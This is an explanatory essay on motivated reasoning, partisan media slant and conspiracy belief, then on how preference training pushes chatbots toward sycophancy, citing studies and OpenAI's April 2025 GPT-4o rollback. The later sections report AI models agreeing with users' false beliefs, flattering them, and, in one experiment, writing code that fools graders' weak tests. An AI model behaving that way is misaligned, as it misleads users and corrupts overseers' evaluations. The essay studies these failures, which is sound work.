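In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed the evidence that wishes affect reasoning. She distinguished the wish to reach an accurate conclusion from the wish to reach a particular one. People who want a particular conclusion still try to see themselves as objective, so they can believe it only if they can build a case for it that seems reasonable.

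In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Men's coffee drinking made no such difference, and among women the effect appeared only when the article described the danger as serious. This is fairly good evidence that a motive affected the women's judgment, because men who drank a lot of coffee had much the same experience of it but less reason to worry.

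The legal scholar Dan Kahan applied the idea to group loyalty under the name identity-protective cognition. A voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion may cost her the respect of her friends. She therefore has more reason to agree with them than to be right. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of results and asked what it showed. In one version it concerned a cream for skin rashes:

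| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Kahan and colleagues asked participants to judge from a table of results whether a skin cream worked. The cream appeared to do harm, since 75% of the people who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who did not, but the largest number in the table made it look effective. Participants who were good with numbers got this right more often. Another version used the same numbers for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. Numerate participants were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it did not. For less numerate participants, the difference was 25 points.

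This result seems to show that clever people use their intelligence to protect their side, although a large Swedish replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find that numeracy made the bias worse. The result also has a more innocent explanation. Someone with good reason to think that gun bans reduce crime may reasonably suspect that she misread a table that seems to show the opposite, so she checks it and finds any mistake she made. When her first reading agrees with what she expected, she moves on without checking.

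### Wishes or prior beliefs

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that most of the standard experiments cannot separate the effect of party loyalty from that of prior beliefs. Researchers can randomly assign which evidence people see, but not whether they welcome it. That depends on people's politics, and people with different politics usually start with different beliefs about the facts. When Republicans distrust a study that Democrats accept, party loyalty may be responsible, or both groups may be judging the study by what they already believed.

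Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) reports a series of survey experiments in which people on opposite sides of an issue usually moved in the same direction, and by similar amounts, after reading the same information. Ordinary updating predicts this. Suppose one person is 80% sure of a claim and another is 20% sure, and both see evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true. The first should rise to 92% and the second to 43%, so they still disagree but are no further apart than before.

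Coppock also found that people tend to dislike messages that contradict their views even as those messages persuade them. This gap between approval and persuasiveness limits how far his results apply to public discourse, because survey participants read what the researcher gives them, while people who choose their own news may never read the argument that would have persuaded them.

To separate wishes from prior beliefs, a researcher needs a message that gives a careful reasoner no reason to trust or distrust its source. Thaler (2020) created such messages in *The Fake News Effect*. Participants answered factual questions, such as what the American murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was above or below their guess. The message came either from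 a source that always told the truth or from one that always lied, and participants estimated the chance that the source was the truthful one.

By her own account, a participant thinks "above" and "below" equally likely. Neither message should therefore change her view of the source, however strong her opinions about crime. In Thaler's model of motivated reasoning, her judgment has an extra term:

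odds that the source is truthful = prior odds × strength of evidence × pull of motive

The design fixes the strength of evidence at 1. If people still trust one message more than the other, the cause is either the motive or a mistake that happens to favor the same message.

In an online study of about 1,000 Americans, participants with a party preference rated messages favouring their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages opposing it. The gap appeared on eight of nine political topics, was larger among stronger partisans, and reappeared in a replication a year later. People trusted welcome messages more than messages on neutral topics, and unwelcome messages less.

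The effect is modest. The average rating was about 57%, so a 9-point gap means roughly 62% for a welcome message and 53% for an unwelcome one. In the formula, the motive has the same effect as an extra clue that is right 55% of the time. The clue in the water-rumour example is right 70% of the time, so it would easily outweigh the motive.

A weak pull can still do damage when nothing opposes it. Participants gave the lying source 6 points *more* trust than the truthful one on political questions, so their truth-tracking gap was negative. The truthful source always told them which way their guess was wrong, and many guesses were wrong in the direction their party would like. They did not make this mistake on neutral topics. (Even a perfect reasoner would have scored only zero here, because the messages contained no clue to the source's honesty.)

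Thaler also checked some rival explanations. Participants might have been cheering for their party instead of reporting what they thought, but accurate answers improved their chance of a bonus, and they also moved their own guesses further toward welcome messages. They might instead have understated their first guesses, then moved toward their real opinion when the second screen made them think harder. This explanation is difficult to rule out completely, though they spent no longer on welcome messages than on unwelcome ones. Wishes probably do affect which claims people accept, but much of what earlier studies attributed to wishes may have come from prior beliefs.

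### The price of a pleasant error

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan offers a reason why wishes should influence beliefs more in politics than at work or in a shop. He treats comforting errors as a good that people consume more of when being wrong does them little personal harm, and he calls this rational irrationality. A voter may enjoy believing that imports ruin the country and still buy an imported car, because a worse car would cost her money.

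Voting on an appealing but mistaken belief costs an individual voter almost nothing. If a bad trade policy would cost her $10,000 and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the outcome, her expected loss is a tenth of a cent. But if most voters do the same, the policy passes and each of them loses the full $10,000.

Caplan's main evidence was a 1996 survey in which ordinary Americans and economists gave very different answers to the same questions about the economy. Differences in income and ideology did not explain most of the gap. If the economists were right, this suggests that the public makes systematic errors, but it does not show that people enjoyed making them. An experiment by John Bullock and colleagues (2015) tested more directly how people answer when accuracy is rewarded. When they paid people small sums for correct answers to factual questions about politics, the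 gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by more than half. Either the money made people think more honestly, as Caplan would predict, or they had known better all along and had been answering to support their party. Both readings imply that ordinary surveys exaggerate how much people sincerely disagree about facts.

### A market for reasons

People cannot simply decide what to believe, even when a false belief would do them little harm. No payment could make someone sincerely believe that the moon is made of cheese. Kunda's point is that people need reasons, and Williams adds that others can supply them. A drinker who wants to believe that he has no problem must make his own excuses. But when millions of people want to believe that their party deserves to govern, others can earn a living by giving them reasons. Commentators, newspapers and broadcasters compete to do this, and their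 audiences reward them with money, attention and status.

Media outlets that give people reasons for what they want to believe can be expected to make mostly true claims, because people cannot use a claim as a reason if they know it is false. An accurate report of an opponent's scandal works very well. Williams notes that, in studies of newspapers, those with mostly Democratic readers give more coverage to Republican scandals, and vice versa. Outright fabrication is among the less common forms of media bias. Outlets can also mislead people with statements that are each true, which is called paltering, and someone who checks the statements one at a time will not catch it. Outlets that do spread falsehoods have to discredit the people who might expose them, which would explain why some partisan broadcasters spend so much time attacking universities and fact-checkers.

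Williams describes his account as speculative. The hardest part to establish is that customers want reasons for a particular conclusion, and do not merely trust sources that share their outlook. He cites three findings as evidence. Partisans will give up money to avoid reading the other side's arguments. They often accept their party's policy reversals, on trade for instance, but still want to hear that the other party is a menace. And when fact-checkers correct a false claim that favoured their candidate, partisans tend to accept the correction and support the candidate as much as before.

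The reversal on trade seems to be the strongest evidence, since people who only wanted their existing views confirmed would have resisted it. The other two findings are weaker because someone might pay to avoid an argument she expects to be tedious and wrong, and one corrected claim may rightly count for little against everything else she knows about a candidate.

Williams assumes that a market needs many customers with the same wish, because good reasons take effort to produce. A chatbot that validates its users could supply those reasons to one person at a time.

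### Slant and competition

Economists often expect competition to improve a product, so it might be expected to make newspapers more accurate. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) work out when this would happen. They illustrate slant with two newspaper reports of an invented rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%, neither of which contains anything false. One has the headline "Recession Fears Grow", gives the number of newly unemployed and quotes a gloomy economist. The other announces a turnaround, mentions a rise of just 0.2 points and quotes a cheerful strategist.

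In the model, a reader dislikes slant, which makes the facts harder to work out, and also dislikes news that contradicts her beliefs. Her displeasure grows with the square of the distance in both cases:

displeasure = c × (report − fact)² + f × (report − belief)²

The weight c measures how much she minds slant, and f how much she minds disagreement. The report that displeases her least differs from the fact by

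slant = f / (c + f) × (belief − fact)

Suppose the fact is 0 on some scale, the reader believes 4, and both weights are 1. The best slant is half of 4, so the newspaper reports 2.

| Report | Displeasure from slant | Displeasure from disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the fact) | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 (her belief) | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The reader dislikes an honest newspaper as much as one that tells her only what she already thinks, and she prefers a compromise to both. If she did not mind disagreement, f would be zero and even a newspaper with no competitors would report the plain fact.

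If every reader believes 4 and a second newspaper opens, it also reports 2, because any other report would please readers less. Competition lowers the price but doesn't change the slant. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest that this could describe coverage of a foreign country that nearly everyone at home dislikes.

When readers disagree with each other, competition makes individual newspapers more slanted. Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −4 to 4, with the fact still at 0. A single newspaper that wants to keep every reader slants toward the average belief, so it reports 0. Two competing newspapers slant toward −6 and 6, one and a half times as far out as their most extreme readers, and report −3 and 3. The reader who believes 4 would be happiest with a report of 2, so her newspaper is more slanted than even she would like.

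The newspapers go this far to avoid a price war. If they were similar, a small price cut by one would take many of the other's readers, but readers of very different newspapers are less likely to switch. This part of the result depends on newspapers charging their readers. Two free outlets that earn a fixed sum per reader from advertising have no price war to avoid, and in the standard version of such models they move toward the middle, as long as readers at the edges do not stop following the news.

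In the model, the two newspapers slant by leaving out different facts, so someone who reads both can put the whole story together. She could not do this if all readers shared the same bias, because both newspapers would then leave out the same facts. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition does. But this helps only people who are willing to read a newspaper that annoys them, and readers who mind disagreement are unlikely to do that.

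In Gentzkow and Shapiro's rival model, readers want accuracy and judge it by how well reports agree with what they already believe. Competition between independently owned outlets can then reduce bias. Both models predict that newspapers will slant their reports toward their readers' beliefs, so we cannot determine which is correct just by finding slanted newspapers. The best remedy for slant depends on which model is correct. Publishing each outlet's record of accuracy should help readers who want the truth and cannot tell who is providing it, but it would do much less for readers who dislike being contradicted.

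### Whether conspiracy theories satisfy the needs

People who keep buying a product presumably get something from it, but Löwenthal and Guterman's comparison with scratching an itch suggests that the relief may not last. Psychologists have tested this mostly on conspiracy theories, which explain important events as secret plots by powerful and malevolent groups.

*The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka, 2017) sorts the motives for believing conspiracy theories into three kinds, which cover most of the traditional list of needs. Epistemic motives are desires for understanding and certainty, existential motives are desires for safety and control, and social motives are desires to think well of oneself and one's group. Conspiracy theories appear well suited to all three. They offer a cause for events that seem random, identify people to blame, and allow a group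 that is doing badly to attribute its failures to sabotage. Believers can also treat contrary evidence as part of the plot.

People with these unmet needs believe conspiracy theories slightly more than other people do. *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) combined 279 studies with about 137,000 participants and found correlations of 0.14 for epistemic motives and 0.16 for existential and social ones. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in belief. The links were weaker in experiments, which are better at showing cause and effect. The epistemic group also includes poor reasoning ability, which may make people easier to fool but is not really a motive.

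Douglas and colleagues concluded that conspiracy beliefs may be "more appealing than satisfying". In the experiments they reviewed, reading a persuasive case for a conspiracy left people more uncertain and with less sense of control. But most participants were students or members of survey panels who were not especially threatened and did not already believe such theories. Learning that a secret group may be running the world would unsettle most people who had not suspected it. Someone who already feels that the world is against her and wants to know why could react differently. In one experiment, people became less satisfied with their society after reading information that threatened its legitimacy, unless they had also read conspiracy theories.

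Studies that follow people over time come closer to testing the beliefs people actually hold. Liekefett, Christ and Becker (2022) followed samples of 405 and 1,012 people and found that more anxious people held stronger conspiracy beliefs on average. But increases in belief were not followed by relief, and in some cases anxiety and uncertainty rose.

In *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024) used four yearly surveys of about 55,000 New Zealanders to compare each person with their own usual level, so that lasting differences between people would not distort the result. When someone's sense of control fell by one point on a seven-point scale, their agreement that official accounts often hide the truth was about 0.05 points higher a year later. A drop in belonging had an even smaller effect, and a drop in self-esteem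 had none. A rise in the feeling that life was meaningful also came before stronger belief, which the theory does not predict.

In the other direction, a one-point rise in conspiracy belief was followed a year later by a fall of 0.04 points in the sense of control. Belonging, self-esteem and meaning did not change. Albath and colleagues therefore found no sign that the belief meets any of the four needs after a year. The harm is also tiny, since multiplying the two effects implies that a one-point loss of control leads, through conspiracy belief, to a further loss of 0.002 points, far too little for a vicious circle. However, they measured belief with a single general question, and yearly surveys would miss any comfort that fades within weeks.

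Granados Samayoa, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Is there anything good about conspiracy beliefs?*, found signs that conspiracy beliefs comfort people. They reasoned that hardship both causes stress and pushes people toward conspiracy theories, which would hide any relief the theories bring. Among 441 Americans surveyed in June 2020, belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19 was almost unrelated to stress. After the researchers adjusted for financial hardship and a general tendency to see conspiracies, people whose belief was one standard deviation stronger reported 0.24 standard deviations less stress. In British data, similar beliefs predicted greater contentment a few months later, but the link weakened over the following year.

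These studies did not assign beliefs at random, and adjusting for two factors closely tied to the belief can create a relationship as well as uncover one. Some of the comfort may also have come from what people believed about the disease itself. One of the two American questions was whether the authorities were deliberately exaggerating the danger, and people who think a virus is mostly harmless have less to worry about. But Granados Samayoa and colleagues found similar results for the other question, whether somebody had released the virus on purpose, which is not a reassuring belief.

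There is less evidence about anger. The review *Irrational Beliefs about COVID-19* mentions a suggestion that blaming someone gives people an outlet for their anger and makes them feel less helpless. In an experiment by Brad Bushman (2002), students who hit a punching bag while thinking about a person who had insulted them were angrier afterward than students who sat quietly. If blaming an enemy works the same way, an agitator's audience would leave angrier than it arrived.

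Together, the studies are compatible with belief bringing either a brief comfort that disappears within a year or so, or no comfort at all. A message could win acceptance in either case, because people decide whether to believe it before they find out how living with the belief feels. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure comfort repeatedly over days and weeks in people who were already frightened or excluded when they first heard the theory.

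## How training on user approval rewards agreement

A newspaper has to pick one slant for many readers, but a chatbot writes a separate reply to each user, so it can agree both with someone who thinks sugar makes children hyperactive and with someone who thinks it doesn't. If people rate replies slightly higher when the replies agree with them, preference training can turn that slight difference into a habit of agreeing, even if nobody at the company intends it.

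### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues use the weight that preference training gives each reply, e^(β × score), to work out exactly when a model will agree with false beliefs more often. (A larger β means stronger training.) Suppose a user states a false belief, and count each reply the original model might write as 1 if it endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Training then changes the share of agreeing replies by

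change in agreement = covariance(agreement, weight) / average weight

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The average weight is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when agreeing replies carry more weight, on average, than correcting ones. The reason for the extra weight doesn't matter. Raters may like agreement itself, or the agreeing replies may be friendlier or better written.

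Suppose that 40% of the original replies agree with the user's mistake, and that agreeing replies score 0.2 while corrections score 0. At β = 1 an agreeing reply has a weight of 1.22 and a correction has a weight of 1, so the new share is

(0.4 × 1.22) / (0.4 × 1.22 + 0.6 × 1) = 45%

At β = 5 the weight of an agreeing reply is 2.72, and agreement reaches 64%.

The same gap in scores has much less effect on a model that hardly ever agreed in the first place:

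| Agreement before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 64% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% |

When there are only two kinds of reply, the covariance contains the factor p × (1 − p), where p is the share of replies that agreed with the user before training. This factor is largest when the model agrees half the time and almost zero when it nearly always gives the same answer. Training therefore shifts a model little if it is confident whatever the user says. A model that answers a plain question correctly may still waver once the user has stated an opinion, and training can then shift it more.

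*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* shows where one model wavered. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports how often the model agreed with users who took one side of a question and with users who took the other. On cats versus dogs, it agreed with one side 100% of the time and with the other 95%. On a question about sugar, the figures were 90% and 74%. On the shape of the Earth and on evolution, it always agreed with one side and never with the other. (These rates describe the model's final behaviour, so they don't reveal how much of it came from training.)

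Average scores can be a poor guide to the effects of strong training. Suppose that 95% of agreeing replies score 0.5 points below the corrections, but the other 5% are especially charming and score 2 points above them. The average agreeing reply then scores lower than a correction. At β = 1, agreement falls slightly, from 40% to 39%. At β = 2, it rises to 67%, because the exponential gives the few charming replies much more weight. A developer who saw sycophancy fall under mild training could wrongly expect stronger training to reduce it further.

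### How raters' preferences enter the score

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model learns the example's gap of 0.2 when raters pick the agreeing reply over the correction in 55% of comparisons. A rater who did this would look almost impartial, but at β = 5 her bias is enough to produce the jump from 40% to 64%.

Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can create the gap in average scores. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, the gap equals the average, across these pairs, of the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply. Agreeing replies can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. For example, they might win 60% of comparisons against nine in ten corrections but only 1% against the tenth, which is outstanding. They would win 54% overall, but corrections would have the higher average score because the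 one lopsided loss lowers the average log odds by more than the nine narrow wins raise it.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A reply that takes the user's side may seem kinder, even to a rater who thinks the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's mistaken opinion and prefer a reply that agrees with it. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, as when a user gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up. Having different people write and judge should reduce it. They did not test this conjecture.

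To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took factual questions from published test sets and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or a user's challenge to the answer, "Are you sure?" For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

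On the remaining prompts the corrections generally scored higher, so the theory predicts that training would make the model less sycophantic there. Shapira and colleagues tested this by having a model write several replies to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of replies to choose from grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so the exact percentages in the examples will not carry over to a real product, but the test suggests that the direction of the change will.

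### What the preference data contain

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, also looked for the bias in raters' choices, using comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They fitted a statistical model to predict which reply a person would prefer from the replies' features. All else equal, people preferred replies that matched the user's beliefs and biases, and this was consistently among the most predictive features. People also preferred truthful replies, but the two preferences conflict when the user's belief is false.

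*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger analysis, found a weaker preference. Much of what users say is correct, so agreement is often the right response. The researchers therefore assessed both whether each user's claim deserved agreement and whether the reply agreed. A language model made these judgments and matched human verdicts about 92% of the time. The analysis covered the Anthropic comparisons, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, a set of choices by people in five countries.

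| Data | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreeable replies was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Arena voters chose the more agreeable reply more often, by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment raters chose the less agreeable one more often, by about 2 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who did the work at Meta, conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that raters generally like flattery and models learn it from them.

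That seems right about raters, but it is less reassuring about training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the Anthropic and Arena data, and the example above needed only 55%. These figures include both deserved and undeserved agreement, so they cannot be put directly into the formula. A reward model could still learn to favor agreement from the many cases where it is deserved, then reward it in cases where it is not. The Community Alignment results are more encouraging because they suggest that the bias depends on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to do.

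Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the bias towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony into grading criteria, then trained a small model to score well on them. Criteria that emphasised a value produced 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played it down. They had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, whereas values picked at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. A developer who asks for supportive replies could easily increase inappropriate agreement without meaning to.

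### Whether training teaches models to mislead their raters

A model can win approval without being right by agreeing with the user or by making a wrong answer look right, as the model with the invented economic studies did. Wen and colleagues found two more set-ups in which approval rose but correctness did not. Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points on the reading questions with a reward model made specially for them instead of the one built from Arena votes, and by 14.3 points on programming problems.

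For the programming problems, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. They typically tried two or three simple ones. To imitate this, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, although a correct program had to pass about 34. The students misjudged 46% of the programs the model wrote after training, compared with 31% before. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read and passed all the students' tests while failing others.

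These results became a standard illustration of the danger, but they now look much less secure. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training code cut the passages off so early that about 87% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained, as judged by GPT-4o. The reward model was not given the passage at all. The model therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one, which left little to reward except plausible invention.

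Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups with the full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from letting the model and the reward model see the evidence. They did not repeat the part with human checkers or rerun the programming set-up, where the code had cut off about a third of the problems. Wen replied that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, which the reward model lacked.

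The rise in accepted wrong answers that Wen and colleagues reported is therefore best read as what happens when neither the model nor its grader has the facts. This also happens outside the laboratory, as when someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, gives only her own side, and then rates the answer. But the experiment is poor evidence about ordinary training, in which developers try to give the grader enough information.

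Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they think it has already had that effect in products. They distinguish paid annotators, who follow instructions, from users, who click on what they like.

### How users rate agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges, in one of the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Those whose chatbot took their side rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the other chatbot.

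Ordinary chatbots behave somewhat like the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues' paper in *Science* found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. An earlier version of the paper used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had blamed the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

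The other chatbot in the live experiment, however, was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in ratings may reflect how much people dislike being blamed, and a fair-minded chatbot might have received much higher ratings.

Praise raises approval only up to a point. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life and replies at five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell when the replies became sycophantic. People seem to have taken heavy praise as a sign of bias. The fall was clearest for conflicts at work. For personal relationships, hyper-sycophantic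 replies seemed warmer than sycophantic ones.

These two findings are consistent if approval rises steeply between blame and mild support, then levels off and falls as support grows stronger. Cheng and colleagues compared two points on either side of the steep rise, while Yu and Rau covered the whole range. If Yu and Rau's curve holds for real users, training on ratings should produce a model that agrees a little too much but doesn't gush. Such a model is better than a gushing one in most ways, but users will find its excess agreement harder to notice. However, Yu and Rau's participants were reading about other people's quarrels, and people may see through praise more easily when it is for someone else.

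### Four versions of one chatbot

Naveed and Fain compared a model's behaviour on standard tests with what people thought of it. They ran all four versions of their chatbot on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The baseline version had no special instructions. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy first, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They told the "soft-sycophantic" version to look for reasons the user might be right and disagree only gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" version to agree even when the facts contradicted the user.

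| Version | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after repeated pressure | Cleared both parties in the same conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The first two columns come from different tests, and the neutral questions are much harder, so scores are comparable only within a column. All four versions showed about the same knowledge when no user had expressed an opinion, but they differed in how they used it when a user kept insisting on a wrong answer. For the last column, the researchers told each chatbot the same story twice, once from each side, and counted how often it told both people that they had done nothing wrong.

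The 200 people in the first study discussed content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the baseline. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any of the other three.

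However, neither sycophantic version had significantly higher ratings than the baseline for respect, satisfaction or trust. The baseline may have left little room for improvement, since its satisfaction ratings were already high and it agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on a test where an impartial model would score 50%. This is the flat part of the curve that Yu and Rau's results suggest, and it means the ordinary product was already about as flattering as its users wanted.

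The four versions also did not differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions. People ended up less confident in 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% with the baseline, but the overall difference among the four versions was no longer quite significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed modest effects.

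In the second study, 198 other people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours, then revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. Those given the objective version added about 15 words, compared with 9 for the baseline and 7 for the soft-sycophantic version, but only the difference from the soft-sycophantic version was statistically clear. A separate AI grader scored the emails on a five-point scale. Scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points in all four groups, with no detectable difference in final quality. The margins of error rule out a difference from the baseline of much more than 0.2 points.

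A company that looked only at these two studies would have little commercial reason to choose the objective version. Users liked it less and wrote no better emails with it. It did better only on the test in which a user insisted on wrong answers, and ordinary users who do this generally do not know that their answers are wrong. If tone explains part of the gap in ratings, a warmer version might keep most of the accuracy and lose less approval.

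### What agreement does to beliefs

Although Naveed and Fain had a null result on opinion change, agreement may still affect beliefs, because a person can keep the same opinion and hold it more firmly. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports both effects from experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers warn of AI "echo chambers" that people would enter willingly, since they prefer sycophantic chatbots and often fail to notice the sycophancy.

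A chatbot can have this effect on a perfectly rational user without telling her anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in which examples people see. Suppose a user is trying to find the rule behind some numbers. She thinks "only even numbers" and "any whole number" are equally likely, and the second is true. A sycophantic chatbot that knows she has the first rule in mind gives her 4, then 10, then 6. All three fit the true rule, but she assumes the chatbot picked them at random. Three random whole numbers would all be even only one time in eight, so her confidence in the wrong rule rises from 50% to 89%. If the chatbot really had picked at random, there would have been a seven in eight chance of at least one odd number, which would have ruled out the wrong rule.

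In the experiment that accompanies this analysis, an ordinary GPT model that had not been told to flatter anyone raised people's confidence by an average of 5.4 points during the task. People who instead saw random examples of the true rule encountered numbers that did not fit their guesses. The model's selection of examples resembles slant by omission in a newspaper, except that it follows one reader's guess, and she has no rival source to compare it with.

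*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in five studies with 3,075 participants. One study lasted three weeks. To separate the effect of praise from the effect of criticism, the neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The sycophantic chatbot immediately gave people emotional support and raised their self-esteem, but over time, dealing with other people felt like more work and was less satisfying. A rating at the end of each conversation would reflect the immediate support but not the later change.

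### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

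OpenAI says that each of the update's changes, including the reward based on users' clicks, had looked beneficial on its own. A hypothetical example shows how adding a modest reward can reverse the effect of training. Suppose agreeing with a user's mistake scores 0.3 points lower than correcting it on the main reward, but 1 point higher on the click reward. If the click reward has 10% of the total weight, agreeing still scores 0.17 points lower overall. If it has 30%, agreeing scores 0.09 points higher, and training begins to encourage it. OpenAI's account gives no weights and calls its explanation an early assessment, so outsiders cannot tell how much the clicks contributed.

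OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. The company tried the new version on a small number of users and measured their clicks, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used it. These all record approval or engagement, so a model that had learned to win clicks would be expected to do well on a test that counted them. The other automated tests also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers worried more about the model's tone and style than about flattery.

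Afterward OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy, and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the user figures look good. The case is stronger evidence than the laboratory studies in that it involved a real product and nobody was trying to produce sycophancy, but weaker in that the only detailed account comes from the company, which changed several things at once.

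### Sycophancy in 2026 models

More recent models still differ considerably in sycophancy. Yu and Rau gave 20 real conflicts to ten models and had the models rate all the replies for sycophancy on a seven-point scale. GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 scored highest, each averaging above 4.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 scored in the low to middle range. Most models took the user's side more in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement in personal conflicts made people less willing to apologise.

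A model may also seem impartial at first but lean toward the user's likely views when pressed. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes conversations in which users revealed their position on abortion and then asked about gun control. Grok's first answer usually hedged, whatever the user's position on abortion. When the user pressed for a straight answer, it leaned toward what someone with that position might want to hear. The audit also shows that such measurements can be unreliable. On a scale from 0 (free access to guns) to 10 (a near-total ban), one AI judge scored a bare "Yes" to free access as 0 and a bare "No" as 6 in nearly every case. The other judge scored both as 5.

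Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the largest effect when they gave models information about the user. They sent 14 models messages that invited undeserved agreement, with and without a description of the user just before each one. The description raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation full of personal details also raised it, even when the details were about somebody else, while a long analytical text on another subject slightly lowered it. OpenAI's remedies in 2025 included more personalization, so that users could adjust how ChatGPT responds to them.

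## How optimising for persuasion changes accuracy

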